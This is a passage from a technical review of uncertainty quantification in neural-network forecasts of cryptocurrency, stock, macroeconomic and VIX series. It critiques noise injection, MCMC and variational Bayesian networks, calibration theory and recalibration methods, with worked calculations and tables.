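It is odd that adding noise to a finished network should make its forecasts more accurate. Suppose a forecast f misses the price y, and a computer adds noise n with an average of zero, independent of y. The expected squared error becomes

E(y − f − n)² = E(y − f)² + Var(n)

which is never smaller than before. The expected absolute error can't fall either. Averaging many runs removes the noise, but it only brings back the original forecast, apart from small effects of the nonlinear layers.

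The noise in this study probably doesn't average to zero, because the paper suggests that ξ lies between 0 and 1. If so, every draw pushes the activation further in the direction of its latest change, as the last column of the table shows. The improvement could then come entirely from this shift, not from the randomness. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and Jay and colleagues did not test it.

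A small calculation shows how the shift could help. Let a network lag slightly behind the market, so that its forecast is 80% of today's price plus 20% of yesterday's:

hₜ = 0.8 pₜ + 0.2 pₜ₋₁

With γ = 0.5 and an average ξ of 0.5, the average forecast m follows

mₜ = hₜ + 0.25 (hₜ − mₜ₋₁)

If mₜ₋₁ equals pₜ₋₁, this becomes 1.25 hₜ − 0.25 pₜ₋₁ = pₜ, so the shift cancels the lag and the network gives the naive forecast. When daily price changes are uncorrelated and have constant variance, the lagging forecast has an RMSE √(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02 times that of the naive one, so removing the lag reduces the error by 1.9%. For a network with a 40% lag, a γ of 1.33 would remove the lag and reduce the error by 7.2%. These reductions are about as large as the reported ones. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require randomness, although a single linear neuron can't show that the real networks lagged.

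The noise is added only after training, so testing whether the shift or the randomness explains the gain requires no retraining. The stochastic network can be run as published and then with every ξ fixed at its mean. If the error is the same, the shift explains the gain. A third version would subtract the mean from ξ, which keeps the random spread and removes most of the shift. If that version also beats the ordinary network, the randomness itself helps. In all three versions, γ should be chosen using data from before the test period.

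### Simulated randomness and estimated uncertainty

A hundred runs of the network give a hundred different prices, but their range is not necessarily a valid prediction interval. Jay and colleagues measured only point error and did not report interval coverage. They also set γ to reduce that error, so the spread of the runs need not match the spread of prices.

The mismatch could be large. In a simple example, the network is a single neuron whose ordinary activation is today's price, and daily price changes are independent and normal with constant variance. With γ = 0.5 and ξ uniform between 0 and 1, the middle 95% of the runs would contain tomorrow's price on only about one day in seven. Even with a larger γ, coverage can't exceed 50%, because all the runs lie on the same side of today's price, while tomorrow's price is equally likely to be on either side. More neurons make the intervals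 narrower. If 100 neurons move together and each has its own ξ, the spread of their average is a tenth as wide and the shift is unchanged.

A method that simulates randomness estimates uncertainty only if it also matches the amount of variation in its forecasts to the size of their errors.

Adding noise to a trained network measures how sensitive its output is to small disturbances. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019) uses this sensitivity to estimate uncertainty in image tasks such as depth estimation. But sensitivity has no natural scale in dollars or percentage points. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) applies dropout to networks trained without it and finds that the method's success depends critically on rescaling the resulting uncertainty. In *Scenarios Generation-based Multiple Interval Prediction Method for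 Electricity Prices* (2025), a generative network turns random inputs into price scenarios, and changing the distribution of those inputs changes both the coverage and the width of the prediction intervals. The paper presents this as a convenience for users with different needs, but it also means that the intervals depend partly on the user's choice of distribution.

Choosing the noise by point error is a particularly poor way to set its scale. An early example is *On randomization of neural networks as a form of post-learning strategy* (2015), whose program adds noise to trained weights and restores the old weights whenever the noise raises the error, so it keeps only noise that happened to fit.

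Adding the noise during training as well does not solve the problem if the network still minimises squared error. By the formula above, the variance of the noise counts as extra error, so training tends to reduce the noise if the network can adjust it. Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, add noise to the weights in both training and forecasting and let the network learn the noise level. They suggest an optional penalty, whose strength must also be chosen, to stop the level from shrinking until the network is practically deterministic. On 200 simulated points, their method gave narrower intervals with higher coverage than Monte Carlo dropout, but raising the noise level still increased coverage by widening the intervals.

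Kalariya and colleagues give a different reason for adding noise to the activations rather than the weights. They argue that noise in the weights could interfere with learning and build up over time, whereas noise in the activations causes only minute changes. *Markov Chain Neural Networks* (2018) reports, by contrast, that a slight change in an early layer can propagate through the whole network and make it unpredictable. To avoid this, it feeds the network a random number as an extra input and trains it to turn that number into outcomes with the right frequencies.

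### Trading on the forecasts

The 2022 follow-up used the stochastic network's forecasts in three existing trading rules. The first uses Bollinger bands, which lie two standard deviations above and below the average price of the past 20 days. The program bought when the 5-day average price was above the 30-day average and the forecast for the next day was above the upper band. It sold when the 5-day average was below the 30-day average and the forecast was below the lower band. The second rule, pairs trading, is a bet that the prices of two coins will converge again after diverging. The third, the Awesome Oscillator, compares a 5-day average price with a 34-day one.

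Kalariya and colleagues simulated an investment of $1,000 in each coin between August 2017 and December 2019. The Bollinger rule with forecasts traded rarely and earned more than any other strategy on all three coins. The oscillator beat the stand-alone strategies on two coins, and pairs trading beat them on one of three pairs.

These returns are weak evidence that the noise improves trading. The study compared the strategies with buying and holding, with the standard versions of the rules and with trading on the network's forecasts alone, but it didn't test a deterministic network in the same three rules. Any reasonable forecast might have improved the returns. The simulation also covers nearly the same dates as the 2020 data, so unless the networks learned from earlier prices, some trades relied on forecasts for days already in the training set. A strategy that trades rarely also provides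 few independent tests of its skill, especially in a period dominated by one boom and one crash.

The 2022 strategies also don't use the spread of the runs. Each rule takes a single predicted price, and the width of the Bollinger bands comes from past prices, so the strategies would work the same way with a network that gave one number. A trader with a calibrated distribution could buy only when a rise was likely enough to justify the risk, or stake less when the distribution was wide.

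### Price models that check their coverage

Dropout is also a form of activation noise, and two recent studies measured its coverage on prices. *HQNN-CL* (2026), a partly quantum network for stock forecasts, combines dropout with temperature scaling, a correction that increases or decreases the stated uncertainty. Its 95% intervals contained 94.9% of outcomes for Microsoft, 96.5% for Systems Limited, 92.8% for Tata Consultancy and 89.5% for Teradata. These figures are respectable except for Teradata's, but they reflect the combined effect of dropout and temperature scaling. In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Monte Carlo Dropout for Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), the dropout network had the narrowest intervals of three models, and coverage was low for all three. The paper counts the narrow intervals as an advantage, but they are one only if coverage can be improved without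 widening them.

A neural stochastic differential equation is closer to the random walk that Jay and colleagues had in mind. Over a short time Δt, the price or its logarithm x changes by

Δx = f(x) Δt + g(x) √Δt ε

where ε is a random shock. One network learns the drift f and another the noise size g. Unlike γ, g can be checked against the data directly. *Conditional Neural SDEs for Financial Time-Series Generation* (2026) rearranges the equation to recover ε from each observed change, and tests on simulated data whether the recovered shocks are normal and uncorrelated. If g were half its proper size, they would come out twice as large as they should.

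The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. *Variational Inference for Lévy Process-Driven SDEs via Neural Tilting* (2026) forecast Nvidia's hourly share price two days ahead, after training on each of 314 rolling 30-day windows. The average CRPS was 0.432 with heavy-tailed shocks and 0.663, about 54% worse, with normal shocks and the same design for the drift. At every coverage level, the heavy-tailed version's prediction intervals contained the actual price about as often as they were meant to.

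Noise can also be added to the inputs of an ordinary network, provided that the training rewards the right amount of spread. *EngressionTS* (Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty, 2026) trains such a network with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several values at once. Like the CRPS, the energy score rewards distance between draws, so the network no longer improves its score by ignoring the noise.

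Even this doesn't guarantee coverage. Tomar and colleagues tested 11 architectures on the hourly electricity consumption of 370 customers (not on prices), and the 95% intervals contained between 46% and 90% of outcomes. For the TSMixer architecture, the noise-trained version had a CRPS of 0.025 and coverage of 49%. A version that output a normal distribution had a worse CRPS of 0.045, but its intervals were more than three times as wide and contained 95% of outcomes. A user who needs reliable 95% intervals would still prefer the second version.

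For Bitcoin itself, *Recurrent Barycenter Encoder* (2026) reports the kind of check that the 2020 study lacks. It compares a learned predictive distribution with a GARCH model and with the plain distribution of all the training data:

| Forecast | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Barycenter Encoder | 50.1% | 91.1% |
| All training data | 47.5% | 89.7% |
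| GARCH | 62.1% | 91.5% |

The models perform about equally at the 90% level, and the GARCH model's intervals are noticeably too wide only at 50%. The learned distribution has nearly perfect coverage at both levels, but it fails a test of the whole distribution at the 5% significance level. Its probability integral transforms average 0.475 instead of 0.5, so Bitcoin tended to do slightly worse than the model forecast.

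## Sampled weights: four stocks before and during the COVID-19 crash

The designers of the cryptocurrency network chose how much noise to add to it. In a Bayesian network, the randomness comes from a posterior, so past prices help determine how much the weights vary. *Bayesian neural networks for stock price forecasting before and during COVID-19 pandemic* (Chandra and He, 2021) uses such a network to forecast four stocks. It approximates the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that moves at random through possible weights and visits the more probable ones more often.

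### Propose, compare, accept or reject

MCMC never needs the posterior's denominator, p(D), because it only compares two sets of weights, w and w′, and p(D) cancels in the comparison:

p(w′ | D) / p(w | D) = p(D | w′) p(w′) / [p(D | w) p(w)]

The simplest version repeats four steps:

1. Propose new weights w′ by adding a small random number to each current weight.
2. Compute the ratio above.
3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay at w if the move fails.
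4. Record the current weights, whether or not they changed.

The earlier example with 250 daily returns shows why this works. Its only unknown is the mean return, whose posterior is normal with a standard deviation of 0.063%. The posterior density one standard deviation from the centre is e^(−1/2), or 0.61, times the density at the centre, so the chain accepts a proposed move from the centre to that point 61% of the time and always accepts the reverse move. The two moves happen equally often when the chain is at the centre e^(1/2), or 1.65, times as often as at the other point, which is the ratio of their posterior densities. The same holds for every pair of points, so in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

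Early draws depend on the starting point, so users discard them (the "burn-in"). Successive draws also resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

Purely random proposals are inefficient for a network, because most random changes to dozens of weights make the fit worse and the chain rejects them. Chandra and He therefore made half of their proposals with a Langevin gradient, which takes one step of ordinary training and then adds noise:

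w′ = w − r ∇E(w) + noise

E(w) is the sum of squared errors on the training data, ∇E(w) is its slope with respect to each weight, and r is the step size, here 0.1. (The paper prints a plus sign before r, but its text describes gradient descent, which needs a minus.) Such proposals favour moves that reduce the error, so the acceptance rule has to correct for this:

probability of accepting = min{1, [p(w′ | D) q(w | w′)] / [p(w | D) q(w′ | w)]}

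Here q(w′ | w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. If a move is ten times as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the correction divides the ratio by ten. Without the correction, the chain would spend too much time at weights with low training error, and the sampled networks' forecasts would differ too little.

A chain can also get stuck near one solution, because poorly fitting weights separate it from the others. A network with five hidden units has 120 equivalent sets of weights, one for each order of the units, and there may be other good solutions that forecast differently. Parallel tempering runs several chains, called replicas, and flattens the posterior for some of them by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is the replica's temperature. Chandra and He used ten replicas with temperatures of up to 2. At T = 2, a ratio of 0.01 becomes 0.1, so that replica accepts a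 move into a poor region ten times as often. Every five steps, neighbouring replicas could exchange weights under a similar acceptance rule, which passed new solutions to the cooler chains. The run produced up to 100,000 samples. Chandra and He used the first half only for exploration, then ran all ten replicas at T = 1 to produce the final draws.

### Four shares, five days ahead

The stocks were 3M (a US manufacturer of household and medical goods), China Spacesat (a satellite maker), Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Daimler (a German vehicle maker). The network passed five past closing prices through five hidden units to forecast the next five days, and had only 60 weights and constants. Chandra and He rescaled prices so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1, and averaged the errors over 30 runs from different starting weights.

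They tested the network in three ways. Before the pandemic, they trained it on data from 2012 to mid-2018 and tested it up to the end of 2019. For the pandemic, they trained it first on earlier prices alone and then on data that included the first weeks or months of the outbreak. The one-day RMSEs were:

| Share | Before the pandemic | Pandemic, trained on earlier data | Pandemic, early pandemic data added |
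|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.078 |
| China Spacesat | 0.018 | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| Commonwealth Bank | 0.026 | 0.115 | 0.070 |
| Daimler | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.060 |

Chandra and He conclude that training on data from an extreme event greatly improves the forecasts. But the last two columns cover different test periods. For China Spacesat, the first pandemic test ran from January to June 2020 and the second only from April to June. For the other three shares, the second test began in May and so left out the March crash. The training periods listed for the second test also start later, although according to the text, the second test kept all the earlier training data. The fall from 0.237 to 0.059 therefore combines the effects of better training data and an easier test. Testing both versions on the same days would separate these effects. Not every forecast improved, either, since 3M's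 five-day error rose from 0.096 to 0.115.

Before the pandemic, the Bayesian network had a lower error than two conventionally trained networks in 16 of 20 combinations of share and horizon, usually by a few percent. Chandra and He did not include the naive forecast, but their figures allow a rough comparison. If prices follow a random walk, the naive forecast's RMSE over five days is √5, or 2.24, times its RMSE over one day, and no other forecast has a lower expected squared error. Dividing the network's five-day RMSE by 2.24 therefore gives an approximate upper limit for the naive forecast's one-day RMSE:

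| Share | Network, five days | Network, one day | Naive forecast, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 0.050 | 0.037 | at most 0.022 |
| China Spacesat | 0.019 | 0.018 | at most 0.008 |
| Commonwealth Bank | 0.040 | 0.026 | at most 0.018 |
| Daimler | 0.046 | 0.027 | at most 0.020 |

On this estimate, "tomorrow equals today" would have beaten the network for all four shares, by at least a quarter.

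The main reason to use a Bayesian network is its uncertainty estimate. Chandra and He draw shaded bands around the forecasts and call the uncertainty quantification robust, but they don't count how many prices fell inside the bands. They also don't state whether the bands include market noise or only the differences between the sampled networks' forecasts. Their description of the plots gives some reason to doubt the bands, which were wider for China Spacesat than for Daimler and Commonwealth Bank even though China Spacesat had the smallest one-day error of the four stocks. The "±" figures in their tables show how much the RMSE varied over the 30 runs, not how often prices fell inside the bands.

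### What a posterior guarantees

A Bayesian interval does come with a mathematical guarantee of coverage. Suppose that nature draws the true weights w from the prior, and then draws the data D and the next return y from the likelihood. The distribution of y given D is then the predictive distribution p(y | D). A 95% interval C(D) contains 95% of that distribution by construction, so

P(y in C(D) | D) = 0.95 for every D

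Averaging over all possible data sets leaves the figure unchanged:

P(y in C(D)) = ∫ P(y in C(D) | D) p(D) dD = 0.95

Averaging over the weights instead must give the same answer:

∫ coverage(w) p(w) dw = 0.95

where coverage(w) is the probability that the interval contains the outcome if w are the true weights. The guarantee thus needs a correct prior and a correct likelihood, and even then it holds only on average over the prior.

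For example, suppose a share's daily returns are normal with a mean of zero. Their standard deviation is 1% with a prior probability of 0.9, and 3% with a prior probability of 0.1. Before any data come in, the 95% interval is ±2.53 percentage points. Its coverage is 98.9% if the standard deviation is 1% but only 60% if it is 3%, which gives a weighted average of 95%. As returns come in, it soon becomes clear which case applies, and the interval moves towards ±1.96 or ±5.88 points.

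### Dawid's argument and the replies

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a stronger result about a single long sequence of forecasts. Each day, a forecaster learns the latest outcome, updates by Bayes' rule and states a probability for the next day's event. A tester then selects days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. If the tester selects infinitely many days, then with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution, the share of selected days on which the event occurs converges to the average probability stated for those days.

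For a 95% interval, the event is that the outcome falls inside it. A Bayesian forecaster must therefore be certain that, in the long run, 95% of the intervals will contain the outcome, and that the same will hold among those issued after a miss or in a volatile week. Christoffersen's test and the dynamic quantile test check for groups of days like these on which coverage fails. The proof treats each forecast as a fair bet. Given the past, the result (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) minus the stated probability has an expected value of zero, so gains and losses average out.

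Only the forecaster has this certainty. Dawid shows that the forecasts will be calibrated if the model includes the true process and the prior doesn't rule it out. Poor calibration discredits the whole model, but a wrong model can still pass a simple check. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster assumes that events are independent and, after r events in n days, gives an event on the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the events cluster, these forecasts still match the overall frequency, but they are too low on days that follow an event.

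Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for coherence, the principle that a person's probabilities must not allow a set of bets that is sure to lose. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run. Correcting the forecasts for a poor record would also be incoherent, because the forecaster already knew that record when making them. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical system, and revise or replace them when they conflict with reality. The dilemma is harmless for an actual statistical system, such as a neural network, because nobody assumed it was infallible.

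In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not this interpretation. He argued that a complete subjective distribution would require specifying in advance how every future observation and discovery would change the forecasts, which no one can do. He also objected that no finite run of outcomes can contradict a statement about an infinite one.

Dawid's theorem also requires that forecasters learn the outcomes of their earlier forecasts. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that forecasters who don't learn the outcomes can expect calibration on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. In the example with two possible standard deviations, a forecaster who never updates the ±2.53-point interval will cover either 98.9% or 60% of outcomes in the long run, not 95%. Chandra and He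 likewise trained their network once per test and did not update the posterior on the test prices, so the theorem does not apply to the network's forecasts.

Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) did, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, with a counterexample in which each event's true probability depends on the stated probability x. The true probability is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x otherwise. An event forecast at 30% then happens 80% of the time, and one forecast at 95% happens 5% of the time. (The Foster-Vohra method avoids this problem only by randomizing its forecasts.) No prior can therefore replace a check against outcomes. Draper argues in *Coherence and calibration* that both principles should guide all Bayesian work.

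### How the guarantee fails for prices

Chandra and He's likelihood assumes that each price equals the network's output plus normal noise with variance τ². The sampler estimates a single τ² for all days and horizons. For Daimler before the pandemic, if this single value matched the average squared error across the five horizons, and the errors were normal, a 95% band would contain 99.3% of prices one day ahead but only 89% five days ahead.

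Assuming constant noise over time is a more serious flaw, because volatility clusters. A longer record doesn't help, since it only concentrates the posterior around an average noise level that is wrong on most days.

The normal distribution's tails are also too thin. If returns follow a Student-t distribution with an excess kurtosis of 6, a 95% normal interval with the correct variance still covers 94.7% of outcomes. But the 99% interval misses 2.1% of outcomes, twice as many as it should, and the 99.9% interval misses eight times as many. Checking only 95% intervals would not reveal this error, which matters to a bank that sets aside capital for rare losses.

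A posterior also doesn't account for a regime that the model leaves out. For three of the shares, the training data for the first pandemic test ended on 28 February 2020, just before the worst of the crash. In that test, Daimler's one-day RMSE was about 4.5 times its earlier level. If the errors were normal and the price scale was the same in both tests, a 95% band based on the earlier errors would have contained only about a third of the outcomes. A later section reports measured coverage from the 2020 crash. The network's output function also keeps every forecast between 0 and 1 on the rescaled axis. If Chandra and He rescaled prices using the minimum and maximum of the training data, the network could not forecast a price below the lowest one in that data. If they used the minimum and maximum of the whole series, information from the test period leaked into the inputs.

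Finally, the guarantee applies to the exact posterior, which a sampler reaches only in the limit. Converged samplers should give nearly the same average error from any starting point. For 3M's one-day forecasts, however, the 95% confidence interval over the 30 runs was ±0.0058, or 16% of the average error, compared with ±0.0007 for one of the conventional networks. This suggests some chains had not converged, and the paper reports no convergence test. A chain that explores only one of several good solutions will usually understate model uncertainty.

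### Letting the noise vary

Two of these problems, constant noise and thin tails, have a common remedy, which is to treat volatility as another unknown. Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks for macroeconomic analysis*, add a stochastic volatility model to a Bayesian network. The forecast is the sum of a linear part, a network f and an error whose variance σₜ² changes every month:

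yₜ = γ′xₜ + f(xₜ) + εₜ, where εₜ is normal with variance σₜ²

log σₜ² = μ + ρ (log σₜ₋₁² − μ) + ηₜ

Here μ is the long-run level of the log variance, ρ is its persistence and ηₜ is a normal random shock. When ρ is close to 1, a turbulent month raises the forecast variance for many months afterwards. Past returns determine the next variance exactly in a GARCH model, but here the shock leaves it uncertain. The predictive distribution is therefore a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions, which has fat tails. If the log variance is normal with standard deviation s, the excess kurtosis is 3(e^(s²) − 1). For s = 1 this is 5.2, which is within the usual range for daily returns.

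The sampler draws the unknowns in blocks, each given the current values of the others. It updates the network's hidden weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient for many steps before each accept-or-reject decision, and then draws the whole history of volatilities. A prior that pulls unneeded weights towards zero limits overfitting. Hauzenberger and colleagues ran 20,000 iterations and discarded the first half. They report that estimating a model takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

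They forecast US inflation, industrial production and employment one month ahead from 120 economic and financial series, for each of the 252 months from 2000 to 2020. Their main measure was the log predictive likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is a proper score, and higher is better. The table compares a network with one hidden layer, with and without stochastic volatility, to a linear model that has stochastic volatility:

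| Target | Log likelihood gain, varying noise | Log likelihood gain, constant noise | RMSE ratio, varying noise | RMSE ratio, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Industrial production | +0.16 | −0.58 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Employment | +0.38 | −5.83 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

A gain of 0.38 means that the density at the actual outcome was typically e^0.38, or 1.46, times as high as the linear model's. For employment, switching off stochastic volatility barely changes the point forecasts but makes the predicted distribution much worse. A few months could account for most of this loss, such as March and April 2020, when US employment fell at a record rate. Under a normal distribution, an outcome k standard deviations from the forecast lowers the log likelihood by k²/2, so a single outcome 50 standard deviations away lowers the total by 1,250, or about 5 per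 month when averaged over 252 months. The constant-noise results also depend on the network's design, since a three-layer version whose activation function could differ between layers still gained 0.28 for employment.

The method with the most accurate point forecasts did not produce the best predictive distributions. For industrial production, a method based on regression trees had an RMSE ratio of 0.88, well below the network's 0.97, but a log likelihood gain of only 0.08. Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute the network's gains during the pandemic to a larger predicted variance rather than better central forecasts. They don't report interval coverage, so the results show that the distributions were better than the benchmark's but don't show whether they were calibrated.

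None of these targets is a price, but an earlier version of the paper, *Enhanced Bayesian Neural Networks for Macroeconomics and Finance* (Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues, 2022), also forecast quarterly changes in the dollar-pound exchange rate and the yearly return of the S&P 500 above a safe interest rate. The network improved on the linear model's exchange-rate forecasts mostly in times of stress. In the last quarter of 2008, when the dollar rose sharply, its log likelihood was more than 4 above the linear model's. A competing network, trained with the variational approximation explained in the next section, did badly on the economic series because its predictive bounds were too narrow.

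Little of the advantage remains when results are averaged over the whole test period. In 2023 slides with the same title, Hauzenberger and colleagues report gains of 0.00 to 0.03 for their main networks on the two financial series, with RMSEs within 3% of the linear model's. On these series, the networks added almost nothing to a linear model that already had stochastic volatility, meaning that its noise could vary.

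## Learned weight distributions: the VIX volatility index

Chandra and He could sample weights at random because their network had only 60 of them. Sampling soon becomes slow as networks grow, and *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found the computing time a burden even for slightly deeper ones. Variational inference is a faster alternative that uses ordinary training to find, within a simple family of distributions over the weights, the one closest to the posterior.

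*Forecasting VIX using Bayesian Deep Learning* (Hortúa and Mora, 2024) applies this method to the VIX, which the Chicago Board Options Exchange introduced in 1993. The index measures the volatility that traders expect in the S&P 500 over the next 30 days, as an annual percentage. The exchange calculates it from the prices of S&P 500 options. A VIX of 20 corresponds to daily returns with a standard deviation of about 1.3%.

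### The evidence lower bound

Let q(w) be the simple distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it is from the posterior:

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

Here E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. No computer can evaluate it directly, because the posterior contains the intractable p(D). Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

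log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The left side, the log evidence, doesn't depend on q, so any increase in the ELBO reduces the divergence by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, never exceeds the log evidence. As Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022) note in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, maximising the ELBO doesn't require computing p(D). Its first term rewards weights that fit the data, and its second penalises moving away from the prior.

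The earlier example of 250 daily returns, in which only the mean is unknown, shows the two terms at work. If q is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, in percentage points, then

ELBO = −(250/2) × [(m − x̄)² + s²] + log s + constant

where x̄ is the sample mean. The maximum is at m = x̄ and s = 1/√250 = 0.063, exactly the posterior found earlier. Without the log s term, the best s would be zero and the method would return a single value. The match is exact only because this posterior is itself normal, which a network's posterior is not.

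The most common choice, called mean-field, gives each weight its own independent normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This doubles the number of quantities to learn and can't represent dependence between weights.

### Training through random draws

Training has to know how a small change in μ or σ would alter the error, but the output of a random number generator has no slope. The reparameterisation trick solves this by drawing the randomness separately:

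w = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal

For a given ε, w is now an ordinary function of μ and σ. Raising μ by 0.01 raises w by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 changes w by 0.01ε.

Suppose μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.10, and the error is (w − 0.20)². A draw of ε = 1 gives w = 0.40, where the slope of the error is 0.40 with respect to both μ and σ. A draw of ε = −1 gives w = 0.20, where both slopes are zero. Each slope averages 0.20 over the two draws, which matches the exact slopes of the expected error, (μ − 0.20)² + σ². But each draw alone is off by 0.20, and such noise slows training.

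Flipout, which Yeming Wen and colleagues proposed in 2018, reduces this noise. Networks usually train on batches of examples. With the plain trick, every example in a batch shares the same random weights, so the noise from those weights doesn't average out across the batch. Flipout randomly flips the signs of the shared deviations from μ for each example, which leaves the distribution of the deviations unchanged as long as it is symmetric around zero. It still fits the same q using the same ELBO, so with enough training it should give the same intervals as the plain trick.

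Multiplicative normalizing flows change q itself. A normalizing flow passes a simple random variable through a series of invertible functions and tracks the density at each step. Where a function doubles the distance between neighbouring points, for example, it halves the density. The result can be skewed or have several peaks. In the multiplicative version, the flow generates a random factor zᵢ for each neuron i that feeds the layer:

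wᵢⱼ = zᵢ μᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼ εᵢⱼ

A zᵢ of 1.2 raises the means of all the weights leaving neuron i by 20%, so the weights vary together, which mean-field distributions don't allow. However, training then needs a second learned distribution to bound the KL term.

### Three networks and their Bayesian versions

Hortúa and Mora used 2,500 daily values of the VIX from 22 August 2013 to 31 July 2023. They trained the networks on the first 2,000, validated them on the next 250 and tested them on the last 250. Each network took 20 days of values as input. WaveNet, originally an audio model, applies filters to past values at widening gaps. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) adapts the same idea, and in this study it fed into an LSTM layer. A transformer learns how much weight to give each day in relation to the others.

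Only the last layer of each network is Bayesian. The draws therefore reflect uncertainty about how to combine the features that the earlier layers compute, but not about the features themselves. The intervals also include market noise, because the study adds the two variance terms given in the first section.

The test RMSEs were:

| Network | Ordinary | Reparameterisation | Flipout | Normalizing flows |
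|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 0.200 | 0.513 | 0.419 | 0.415 |
| TCN | 0.189 | 0.458 | 0.423 | 0.384 |
| Transformer | 0.449 | 0.782 | 0.889 | 0.827 |

Every Bayesian version was less accurate than the ordinary network, and the TCN's error doubled even with the best method. Hortúa and Mora rescaled the index by its interquartile range, which was 8.11 points over the whole period. If the errors are in these units, the TCN's rose from about 1.5 to 3.1 VIX points. The paper doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. One possible cause is that each forecast came from a single draw of the weights instead of the average of many, which would add the randomness of the draw to the error.

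The study also compared 27 standard forecasting methods. The naive forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's, came first with an RMSE of 0.240. The TCN's RMSE was lower, at 0.189, but the two figures seem to be in different units. The naive forecast's average error was 0.211, or 1.54%, which implies that its errors are measured in VIX points, on days when the index was near 14. The study therefore doesn't show whether any of its networks beat the naive forecast.

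### Correcting the intervals after training

Recalibration leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its stated probabilities to match its record. The simplest version is standard deviation scaling, which Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. It multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor s and leaves the point forecasts unchanged. For normal distributions, the s with the highest likelihood satisfies

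s² = average of [(outcome − forecast) / predicted standard deviation]²

Levi and colleagues calculate the scaling factor s on data the network was not trained on. Networks are usually overconfident, so s is usually above 1. The dataset in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) is an exception. The average there was 0.31, so the standard deviations need to be multiplied by √0.31, or 0.56. The paper points out that a single factor can always correct the average but can't make uncertainty track errors from case to case unless the two were already correlated.

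Kuleshov and colleagues correct each probability level separately with quantile mapping, which uses the calibration curve described earlier. If 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the forecasts' 95% quantiles, the method relabels the 95% quantile as the 80% quantile. In general, it replaces the forecast F(y) with R(F(y)), where R(p) is the share of past outcomes that fell below the p-quantile. They smooth R with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases.

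On the "stocks" dataset, quantile mapping reduced the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network from 0.183 to 0.024. It reduced the error in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and model. Unlike scaling, it can correct the shape of a distribution as well as its width, but it needs more data. With 250 days of data, only about six outcomes should fall below a correct 95% interval and six above it, so the mapping is least reliable at the ends of the interval.

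Levi and colleagues object that quantile mapping can make almost any forecast appear calibrated, even if its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors. In their example, outcomes are always normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the forecaster issues a fat-tailed Cauchy distribution and picks its width at random each time. The correct share of outcomes still falls below each quantile, because the ratio of two independent normal variables has a Cauchy distribution. Levi and colleagues therefore group forecasts by their stated standard deviation and compare that figure with the actual error in each group.

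### What the scaling factors measure

Hortúa and Mora chose scaling. They report one factor for each network and method, with the calibration error in brackets:

| Network | Reparameterisation | Flipout | Normalizing flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 0.73 (0.085) | 0.74 (0.092) | 0.88 (0.032) |
| TCN | 0.86 (0.041) | 0.75 (0.078) | 0.88 (0.020) |
| Transformer | 0.67 (0.126) | 0.70 (0.105) | 0.76 (0.077) |

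All nine factors are below one, so the intervals were too wide and contained more outcomes than they should have.

How much too wide is harder to tell, because the paper's text and formula disagree. According to the text, the factor c multiplies the uncertainty. The formula, however, chooses c to minimise

√ average of (p − c × p̂)²

where p is the stated probability of an interval and p̂ is the observed share of outcomes inside it. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), which the study cites for this formula, there is no c. To rescale the uncertainty, c would have to change the intervals, and p̂ would then change as a result. Multiplying p̂ itself makes little sense. With c = 0.67, even an infinitely wide interval would count as containing only 67% of outcomes.

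A calculation can show which version the study used. Suppose that errors are normal and that every interval is too wide by the same factor. For the nine probability levels in the study, 10% to 90%, the printed formula gives:

| Intervals too wide by a factor of | Correct multiplier | Factor from the formula | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.027 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.053 |
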